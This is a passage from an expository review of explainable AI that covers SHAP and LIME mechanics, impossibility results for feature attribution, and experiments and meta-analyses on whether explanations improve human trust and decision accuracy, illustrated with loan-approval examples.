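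Biecek and Samek make a milder claim than their paper's title, which seems to rule out justification altogether. They accept that people use explanations to justify decisions, and argue that methods for questioning models have been neglected. They agree that explanations can give lay users unfounded trust. They read Rudin's criticism of explaining black boxes as aimed at explanations that mask or excuse models that may not work. They think developers should still question every kind of model, especially in high-stakes uses.

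An explanation can be less accurate when it is used to investigate a model than when it is used to justify a decision. If SHAP indicates that the postcode matters, an engineer can change the postcode on a thousand applications and count how many decisions change. If the explanation was wrong, she has lost only a few hours. A refused applicant usually can't run this test, so if the bank justifies its decision with the same explanation, it is asking him to rely on something it may not have tested.

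Biecek and Samek also recommend comparing the models in a Rashomon set, which perform about equally well but behave differently. Such models create a further problem for anyone who justifies a decision by a model's accuracy. If the bank could have chosen any of five equally accurate models, and two of them would have approved the man, accuracy alone gives the bank no reason to refuse him by one of the other three. Biecek and Samek suggest choosing among these models by other criteria, such as robustness or less discrimination.

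They also reject the idea that each prediction has one true explanation that methods should approximate, because several explanations may be equally valid. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that there is a true answer, given by the causal model that governs the system. If he is right, researchers would have a standard for checking explanations. But a correct causal account could still describe an indefensible rule and, as Selbst and Barocas note, it need not be intuitive.

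### Are people held to a lower standard?

People usually accept a loan officer's short explanation for refusing an applicant, even though the officer may not know what actually led to the decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems. They argue that critics may be holding algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are.

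In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reconstructs the double standard argument in order to reject it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The conclusion is that this worry is a mistake.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. People may accept the officer's opacity because they cannot do much about it. A bank can test a model on a thousand altered applications, but it cannot run the same test on an officer, because she would remember the earlier ones. A hidden fault in the model also affects every applicant the bank scores, whereas an officer's bias affects only the people she deals with. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, arguing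 that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation.

Demanding more transparency can do harm if it leads people to reject better systems. The Psychologist reports a research team's warning that social welfare may suffer if we demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people "we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine responds that "yet more accurate" is an important qualifier. The warning does not apply unless someone has shown that the algorithm is more accurate.

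In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters disputes the first premise, arguing that human decision-making is sometimes much more transparent than the argument allows. When people give a reason for a decision, Peters says, they often then regulate their thoughts and actions to fit it. An officer who tells the man that she refused him over two missed payments will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant with two missed payments the same way. Even if the missed payments weren't what led her to refuse him, the reason she gave becomes a guide to her later decisions. AI explanation systems have no such effect on the models they describe. Peters warns that they may therefore mislead people, who are used to others acting in line with the reasons they give.

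An explanation from LIME, for example, holds only for applications similar to the one it explains. It might list missed payments as the main factor against one applicant, while the model approves someone else with the same missed payments. The model is consistent in that it gives identical applications identical scores, but the explanation doesn't commit it to deciding later applications on the same grounds. The explanation helps predict those decisions only to the extent that it is faithful to the model.

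Peters's reply is strongest for people who make similar decisions repeatedly and have colleagues or courts to remind them of what they said. It is weaker for an official who makes one unusual decision and never returns to it. If the officer really refused the first applicant because of his accent, applying her rule about missed payments consistently afterwards doesn't make her explanation of his refusal true. It doesn't make her stated reason a good one either, since people can also commit themselves to bad rules.

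Babic and colleagues (2026) agree with Zerilli and colleagues that the human mind is much like a black box, but they conclude that people should ask for normative reasons for both human and machine decisions. They suggest that people ask for a machine's motives because, in ordinary life, knowing a person's motives helps others decide whether to trust that person in future. A machine has no readily discernible motives, but the people who run it can make commitments. A bank could tell the man that his missed payments counted against him and his postcode did not, test the model regularly against that statement, and retrain it whenever it fails. The statement would then bind later decisions in the way Peters describes, because the bank's staff would keep to it.

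## Do explanation algorithms report what the model actually does?

When a bank tells an applicant that his missed payments counted against him and his postcode did not, it makes a claim about its model. The bank might base that claim on LIME or SHAP, algorithms that run the model on altered versions of his application and summarize the results in a few numbers. Whether those numbers support the claim depends on which altered versions the algorithm uses and how it summarizes the results.

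### How LIME fits a simple model around one input

LIME first rewrites the input as a list of components that are either present or absent. In a text the components are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, which the algorithm can grey out. It makes its altered copies by switching off a random selection of components in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then picks a small number of components and, using only those, looks for the linear model g that minimises

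Σ exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the copies z. The bank's model gives a copy the output f(z), and D(x, z) is the copy's distance from the original input x. σ controls how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. If σ is small, LIME describes how the model treats applications almost identical to this one, and if σ is large, the description also covers quite different applications. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's makers chose such settings by rule of thumb. Two banks using the same model could therefore give the same applicant different explanations.

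Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. The components may be too crude. For example, no selection of patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The model may also be so nonlinear near the input that no linear model matches it, in which case "there may not be a faithful explanation". LIME can detect a poor match because the sum above measures it, and they suggest showing the user an estimate of how good the match is.

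### How SHAP averages over subsets

SHAP measures how the model's expected output changes as one learns the applicant's features one at a time. Write v(S) for the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S. The share of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, n is the total number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when one learns the value of feature i after learning the values of those in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

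The refused loan applicant has three features, which we can learn in six orders. Suppose that learning his income lowers the expected score by 0.18 if we don't yet know about his missed payments, but by only 0.12 if we do, because those have already lowered the score. Income comes before the missed payments in three of the orders and after them in the other three, so its share is the average of the two effects, −0.15. Income doesn't lower the score by 0.15 in any of the six orders, and the list of shares doesn't show that the two features interact.

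Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fitting procedure can also produce SHAP values if the limit on the number of components is removed and the distance weights are replaced with weights from a particular formula.

Most models can't run on an incomplete application, so to compute v(S), the algorithm fills in the unknown features with values from other people and averages the outputs. Two small examples show how much the explanation depends on this comparison with other people.

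### A share of zero for a feature that matters

SHAP can give a share of zero to the only feature that affects a model's score. Suppose a model has one feature x, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the score is f(x) = x. The average score is 1. SHAP divides the difference between a person's score and the average among the features. For a person with x = 1 that difference is zero, so x gets a share of zero, even though raising it to 2 would double the score.

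Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this kind of result on the grounds that a feature exactly at its mean does not contribute to the output's deviation from the mean. Zero is the right answer if someone wants to know why this person's score differs from the average, but not if they want to know whether changing x would help. An applicant with an average income could see a zero beside "income" and conclude that earning more would make no difference.

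Models that behave in opposite ways can both give x a share of zero. If f(x) = 2 − x, the average score is again 1 and the share at x = 1 is again zero, but now raising x lowers the score. The share is also zero for a model that outputs 1 for everybody.

Liu and colleagues read zeros this way in a published study that used Shapley values to judge which eligibility rules cancer trials could drop. They took values close to zero to mean that a rule "had no effect" on a measure of patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes the study and argues that a value near zero can't guarantee this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

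### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Suppose a model has two features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal chance. The score is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂. A person with both features at 1 scores 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and SHAP divides that 0.5 between the features. The result depends on how the algorithm fills in an unknown feature. The conditional version takes values only from people who share the known features, while the marginal version takes them from everybody.

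| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, knowing nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knowing only x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing only x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| Share of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The versions differ when one knows only x₂. Everyone with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the conditional version gives an expected output of 1 and credits x₂ with the rise. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), x₂ matches x₁ in only 80% of cases and still gets a share of 0.15.

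Janzing and colleagues use the case of two equal features to argue for the marginal version. They argue that to learn what an input does to a program, one should set that input and leave the others as they were, as in an experiment. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional version and used the marginal one as an easier approximation. On this view, they should have defined SHAP by the marginal version. According to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, people mainly use the marginal version.

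The conditional version can also be useful. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model that uses body mass index but not weight. The conditional version still gives weight some credit, which can reveal hidden dependencies. This could help someone investigating discrimination by a bank whose model doesn't use race but does use a postcode that acts as a proxy for it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal version for explaining the model ("true to the model") and the conditional version for exploring relationships in the data ("true to the data"). This seems sensible, but a reader who sees a share of 0.25 can't tell whether the model uses the feature at all without knowing which version produced it.

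The marginal version also has a drawback, because it runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. With hospital records, it might run the model on the record of a pregnant man. Training doesn't ensure that the model's outputs are sensible in such cases, but those outputs still affect the SHAP values of real patients. Günther and colleagues prove, for a simple two-feature setting, that altering the model only on impossible inputs can change the SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data.

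Correlated features also make explanations unstable. Suppose the bank retrains its model and gets f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. Every real applicant receives the same score as before, but the marginal shares switch from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models can rely on different features, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. In this example, a faithful ranking has to put x₁ first for the old model and x₂ first for the new one. A stable ranking has to stay the same, and a complete one has to put one feature above the other. The bank could avoid the contradiction by reporting the two features as tied, but the ranking would no longer be complete.

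### Disagreement between methods, and an early test

At x = 1 in the one-feature example, the gradient (the rate at which the score changes with x) is 1 and the SHAP value is 0. Krishna and colleagues have documented such disagreement between attribution methods, and Bordt and colleagues count it against the methods. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* offers a reason for it. Eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several based on gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error.

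So two conflicting lists of features may both be correct. But a loan officer who receives both has to know which neighbourhood fits her question, and the lists won't help her choose.

An early experiment found a more basic fault in some saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and computed the maps again. This erased everything the networks had learned, so maps that reflected that learning should have changed, but some barely did. Those maps must have depended mostly on the photograph, so a doctor who found one convincing would have found it about as convincing if the network had learned nothing.

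Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network somehow. Later researchers asked how much we can conclude from explanations that do depend on the model, and some answered by proving theorems about whole families of methods.

### When attribution does no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the model behaves near one input, for instance whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. The user has only the attribution to go on. One can grade any rule for answering such a question by its sensitivity, the chance of detecting the behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity, the chance of correctly reporting its absence. Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 and 0.5, and someone who always answers yes gets 1 and 0. All such guessing adds up to 1. The theorem states that for any rule based only on the attribution,

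sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The theorem has three conditions:

- The shares add up to the gap between the output and the average, and if the features don't interact, each feature's share depends only on its own part of the model. SHAP meets this condition, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.
- The models that the user considers possible include functions made of straight pieces joined together. Ordinary neural networks can represent these.
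- Some of the reference data lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

The proof changes the model far away from the input. In the earlier example, f(x) = x, we can let the model accept values between the whole numbers and change its outputs only away from x = 1. If it outputs 5 instead of 2 at x = 2, the average rises to 2 and the share at x = 1 becomes −1. If it keeps the original output at x = 2 but outputs −3 instead of 0 at x = 0, the average falls to 0 and the share becomes +1. In both cases a small increase in x from 1 still raises the score. Similar changes work for models whose score falls near x = 1, so any share can occur whether the score is rising or falling there.

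Sensitivity and specificity here refer to the least favourable models, so the theorem doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong about half of the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages, and they show that for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution can be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five with tabular data and three with images. To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and two gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method did about as well as guessing on the images.

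The networks were small by today's standards, and the image tests treated single pixels as features, so these tests are weak evidence about whether a heat map highlights the right region of a photograph. The theorem still applies to larger networks, since they can represent everything smaller ones can.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for small enough changes, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny change. SHAP compares an applicant with the whole population, while the user in the theorem is asking about applications close to his own. The applicant who saw a zero beside his average income mistook the first kind of comparison for the second.

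### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask for less. They don't require an explanation to answer any particular question, only to tell the reader something about the model. Consider all the models that could have given this applicant a score of 0.55. An explanation is informative if the models that also fit the explanation form a less flexible set:

R(models that match the output and the explanation) < R(models that match the output)

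R is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is. It measures how closely, on average, the best function in the set can match labels assigned to n random points by coin toss. If the explanation leaves R unchanged, the model could still make practically any decision about other applicants.

They apply the definition to gradients, SHAP values, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule such as "income below £35,000 and at least two missed payments", together with the proportion of matching applicants who get the same decision.

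| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is bounded and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | It covers some real cases |
| Counterfactual from a local search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth |
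| Provably nearest counterfactual | – | The model is any tree or continuous function |

Gradients can fail to describe even a nearly linear model. Suppose the model's output follows a straight line with very small, very steep ripples. The gradient at one point then depends on which side of a ripple the point is on, so we can't infer the line's slope from it.

The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour across the whole population. It holds even for additive models, in which each feature contributes separately. SHAP seems well suited to such models, and the readable pneumonia model was almost one of them. Each SHAP value is then exactly the height of the feature's curve at the patient's value, minus the curve's average height. But this is only one point on the curve. If the curve can jump arbitrarily, a doctor can't infer anything about patients of 50 or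 70 from the height at age 60, but could see the whole curve by looking at the model itself.

The proofs assume that the algorithms compute everything perfectly and that nobody is trying to deceive, so the problem can only be worse in practice. Collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative by itself.

One might object that an explanation only has to give the reasons for one decision, not show how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues reply that the algorithms all work by probing the model on other inputs, so their results should carry some information about those inputs. This reply is convincing for a bank or regulator that wants to draw wider conclusions, but less so for an applicant who cares only about his own case.

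It also matters how complicated real models are. Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, and Günther and colleagues mention accurate image classifiers whose outputs curve only gently. Their definition distinguishes explanations that give some information from those that give none, but it doesn't measure how much they give, so a bank can't yet use it to check whether its own model is simple enough.

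### Narrower questions and stronger guarantees

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model to answer it, as an engineer does when she changes the postcode on a batch of applications. For numerical features, they calculate how many runs are enough, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. By their formula, five runs would give a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and they put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features at once.

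Counterfactual explanations already answer a narrow question. If the bank tells the man that it would have lent to him at an income of £45,000, it can confirm this by running the model once. In the table, such a statement counts as uninformative because the model might still refuse him at £46,000. Most software also finds counterfactuals by a local search, which may miss that the model would have accepted him at £38,000. A provably nearest counterfactual would rule out such a miss, because the model would refuse every application closer to the man's own.

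Guarantees of this kind are the main way to make explanations informative for complicated models. An anchor without exceptions covers a whole region of cases, and so does a gradient if someone proves a limit on how much it varies within a certain distance. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study outsiders who distrust the provider and pool the decisions and explanations they receive to check them for consistency, and prove bounds on how many queries this takes.

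Researchers have also extended SHAP to report interactions. In the loan example, a separate entry for income and missed payments together would show the interaction hidden by the average of −0.15. Jessica Hullman, reporting on a talk by von Luxburg, explains that these extended values reproduce a model faithfully once they include its largest interactions. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs and about 70 trillion subsets. Hullman complains that the guarantees hold in simple cases, where people hardly need explanations, and are of little use for deep networks.

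Using interpretable models, as Rudin prefers, avoids the problem because people can read the model directly and don't need an approximation of it. For other models, Günther and colleagues conclude that one can't deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. They find it hard to imagine using such explanations for audits, regulation or high-risk applications, including under the European Union's AI Act.

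### What a faithful explanation leaves unproved

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be worthless. Günther and colleagues imagine an algorithm that returns the model's output as the explanation of that output. The bank would then tell the man that he scored 0.55 because he scored 0.55. That explanation depends on the model, is specific to him and contains nothing made up.

Suppose instead that the bank has a faithful and informative explanation, which shows that income and missed payments affect its scores while the postcode never does. The scores could still be inaccurate, because the model might give missed payments twice the weight it should. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia networks would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but it would have taken a doctor to see why that was dangerous.

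The explanation also does not identify causes outside the computer. Janzing and colleagues specify that an input causes the program's output, whatever the causal relations in the world. If eight years with one employer raises the man's score, a ninth year might raise it further without making him any more likely to repay.

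## Do explanations make people trust AI more, and decide better?

A list of feature shares can affect a loan officer's trust in a model, her reliance on it and the accuracy of her decisions, whether or not the list is faithful. Researchers measure these effects separately.

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people, for instance, whether they would use the model, or how much they agree on a seven-point scale that it is competent. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right, but reliance is harder to measure.

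### Scoring reliance

The simplest measure is how often people accept the advice they get. But an officer who would have refused the applicant anyway also counts as accepting a recommendation to refuse him. Researchers can avoid this by asking for her own judgement first, then showing her the recommendation, and then asking for her final decision. Suppose she does this for 100 applications, each of which she should either grant or refuse (the figures are invented):

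| Her first judgement | Model's advice | Applications | Follows the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 86 | 78 |

She accepted 90% of the right advice (72 of 80) and 70% of the wrong advice (14 of 20), but mostly because she already agreed with it. Only the two middle rows show whether the advice changed her mind. She switched to the right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where only the model was right, and to the wrong answer in 4 of the 10 where only she was right. With perfectly appropriate reliance, she would have switched in all 20 and in none of the 10, and got 90 right. She actually got 78 right, more than the 70 she would have got alone but fewer than the model's 80.

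A drawback of this design is that people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to change it than they would be in ordinary work.

### How the same change in behaviour can raise or lower accuracy

Suppose that an explanation makes people more willing to accept advice of both kinds. They now accept right advice 85% of the time instead of 75%, and wrong advice 60% of the time instead of 40%. If there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, so

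accuracy = (share of advice that is right × acceptance of right advice) + (share that is wrong × rejection of wrong advice)

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, accuracy without explanations is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 72%. The other results follow in the same way:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | 75% | 85% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 40% | 60% |
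| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 72% | 76% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 67.5% | 62.5% |

A researcher would report that explanations improve decisions after testing the better AI, but that they do harm after testing the worse one. Explanations raise accuracy only when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Yet people behave identically in both experiments, and explanations make them worse at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice shrinks from 35 percentage points to 25. Accuracy rises with the better AI only because most of the extra advice people accept is right. Their accuracy would be even higher, at 80%, if they accepted all of that AI's advice without reading any explanations.

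So a gain in accuracy does not show that an explanation helped people judge the advice. To test whether it did, researchers have to report separately how people responded to right advice and to wrong advice.

### Experiments on stated trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied trust in AI by working with law students familiar with American bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether he would flee or commit another crime. The students' top choices were past jail terms and missed court dates, and the facts they most wanted left out were race and gender.

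Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. The model was a set of readable if-then rules, so students could judge it directly, and it was right about 83% of the defendants in the test data. They also built three explanations of the model in the same if-then form, each of which matched its output for at least 97% of defendants. They showed each of 41 students either the model or one explanation and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

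| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The third explanation could match the model's outputs without using race because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. The students consistently applied a sensible standard, but two of the groups applied it to a false description of the model, even though all the students had been warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

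Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, though chance is very unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between 9.1% and 88%. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanations to mislead, and did not test what LIME or SHAP would have shown. But an algorithm that looks only for a simple match to the model's outputs has no criterion that favors the honest explanation over the misleading one. More encouragingly, students who saw an explanation that disclosed race and gender distrusted the model almost as often as those who saw the model itself. Of six other students who could explore different explanations of the model for themselves, only one trusted it.

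People may also trust a system that has no accuracy. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge beside the text moved as they typed, and was captioned as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. It actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters, drifting slightly in one direction. The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

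These people were the best available judges of their own moods, and many of them tested the gauge. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise, and took this as a sign that it understood the words. Others made excuses for it, including one who said they had not given it enough to work with. A few thought it had detected their real feelings behind what they wrote.

Springer and colleagues call this a small pilot. They did not compare the gauge with one that wasn't described as intelligent, so they can't say how much the description contributed. The drift would also have matched some people's moods by luck. They didn't vary the explanation either, so the result doesn't show whether explanations raise trust. It does suggest that a high trust rating is poor evidence that a system works, and a rating that goes up when someone adds an explanation must be poor evidence too.

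### Experiments on reliance and accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied how people use AI advice in three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the people. Earlier researchers had found that explanations improved joint performance only where the AI was more accurate than both the person alone and the person with the AI. People can improve there just by accepting more advice, as in the worked example.

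People did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, as assumed in the worked example.

Experts behaved somewhat differently on a realistic task. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model, and others came from models with a deliberate bias, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations as heat maps on the chest X-rays.

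| | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heat maps recovered about 2 of those points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps pointed to parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so they should have recovered most of the loss if explanations let experts catch a flawed model. The explanations did not cause the further harm that the results of Bansal and colleagues might lead one to expect, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they protected anyone either. The clinicians were working through short written cases online, and a doctor at a bedside has more information and more at stake.

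*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 paper by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports a more recent experiment on the psychological process by which explanations might lead people to make mistakes. The researchers asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received AI advice, and 102 of them also saw SHAP explanations. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time, so that there would be enough wrong advice to study. They gave participants no feedback on their own accuracy or the AI's.

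They measured reliance by counting switches, as in the loan officer's table. Over the 12 cars, people made an average of 0.6 useful switches and 1.0 harmful ones, so the advice hurt more than it helped. This is partly because they had more chances to make harmful switches. Someone whose first judgements are right 70% of the time, using an AI that is right half the time and errs independently of her, can expect about 4.2 chances to make a harmful switch and only 1.8 to make a useful one. She could handle both kinds of case equally well and still make more harmful switches.

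People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and were more willing to hold it responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with similar trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people notice wrong advice but also make them more deferential.

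The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, and the results of that comparison don't support all of that conclusion. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.23 with perceived transparency, but only at about 0.10 with trust in the AI's competence, 0.04 with useful switches and 0.11 with harmful ones. In a sample of 200, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment therefore shows that SHAP explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but not that they raised trust or led to more mistakes. The rest of the argument depends on comparing people who felt differently about the AI. They reported those feelings after the task, and some might have called the AI competent because they had often deferred to it.

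### What the experiments show when pooled

Experiments have produced different results, so several researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. To compare scores from different tasks, they divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

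The analysis most directly about explanations is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). It pools 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, participants chose between two options, and the researchers compared separate groups of participants.

| AI with explanations compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
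| AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI alone, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people given AI advice with explanations would score about 5 points higher than people working without help, but only about 1 point higher than people given the same advice without explanations. A company that compared its explained system only with unaided staff could easily credit the explanations with a gain that came mostly from the AI's predictions.

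Even the 1-point gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for flaws such as unclear randomisation or the removal of participants after the experiment. The estimated benefit of explanations over AI alone was 0.05 in the studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero. This does not prove that explanations have no effect. The low-risk studies are compatible with anything from a very small loss to a gain of 1.4 points on the same task, which makes a large average benefit unlikely.

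The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for feature attributions was statistically significant, but the differences among the three could easily be due to chance.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader analysis of when people and AI do better together than apart. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers. (An experiment that tests several groups or uses several measures yields several effect sizes.) It compares people working with AI against people alone, and also against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In the loan example, the officer's 78 is a gain by the first comparison and a loss by the second. The pooled effect sizes have the same pattern, with a gain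 of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two.

Explanations did not significantly affect either result. Vaccaro and colleagues call this surprising given how much attention explanations receive, and suggest that researchers shift to other questions, such as how to divide a task between a person and an AI. Their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's because they compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that did not, and these differ in many other ways. Haag required each study to have its own control group.

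*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later analysis covering only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

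Like the comparison of an explained AI with no AI, that result does not show that the same system would have helped less without its explanations. Systems that provide explanations may be better in other ways or be used on more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues present the finding as exploratory and warn that such features overlap across studies. They also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work themselves. The finding justifies controlled experiments on explanations from generative AI, but it is too weak to overturn Haag's result for ordinary two-way choices.

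### How far the results apply to real decisions

Many participants in this research were members of the public, recruited online and paid to do tasks they had never done before. Among the studies in *AutoAnalysis*, such workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. A loan officer with ten years' experience may notice things in an explanation that these workers would miss. The clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment gained little protection from the heat maps despite their expertise, but that was one experiment with one type of explanation.

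The tasks are also short. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the experiments in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical experiment, people made 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. People who never learn the right answers have little chance to discover when an AI's explanations accompany good advice and when bad. Loan officers do eventually learn whether the applicants they approved default, but not whether those they rejected would have.

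Berger and colleagues found that when people working with an AI were given explanations but no feedback, they performed worse together than the better of the two would have alone (148 effect sizes). When people also got feedback, the combination tended to perform better than either alone (24 effect sizes). None of these experiments assigned feedback at random, so the difference may have other causes. But because most of the effect sizes came from people without feedback, the pooled results mostly describe people who had no opportunity to learn from it.

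They also cite an argument by Jessica Hullman and others that many experiments do not give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. This is partly true of the used-car experiment. Its participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had reduced a 98% accurate model to the reliability of a coin toss. Some deference to a computer that compares car prices would normally be reasonable, so their mistakes are weak evidence of a flaw in how people think.

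Much of the evidence comes from older systems, and AI has become far more capable since many of the experiments were run. The 2024 analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and Haag's studies mostly used post-hoc explanations of models that sort cases into two classes. People who work with a more accurate AI lose less by accepting everything it recommends, but they also see fewer errors that could teach them when to reject its recommendations.

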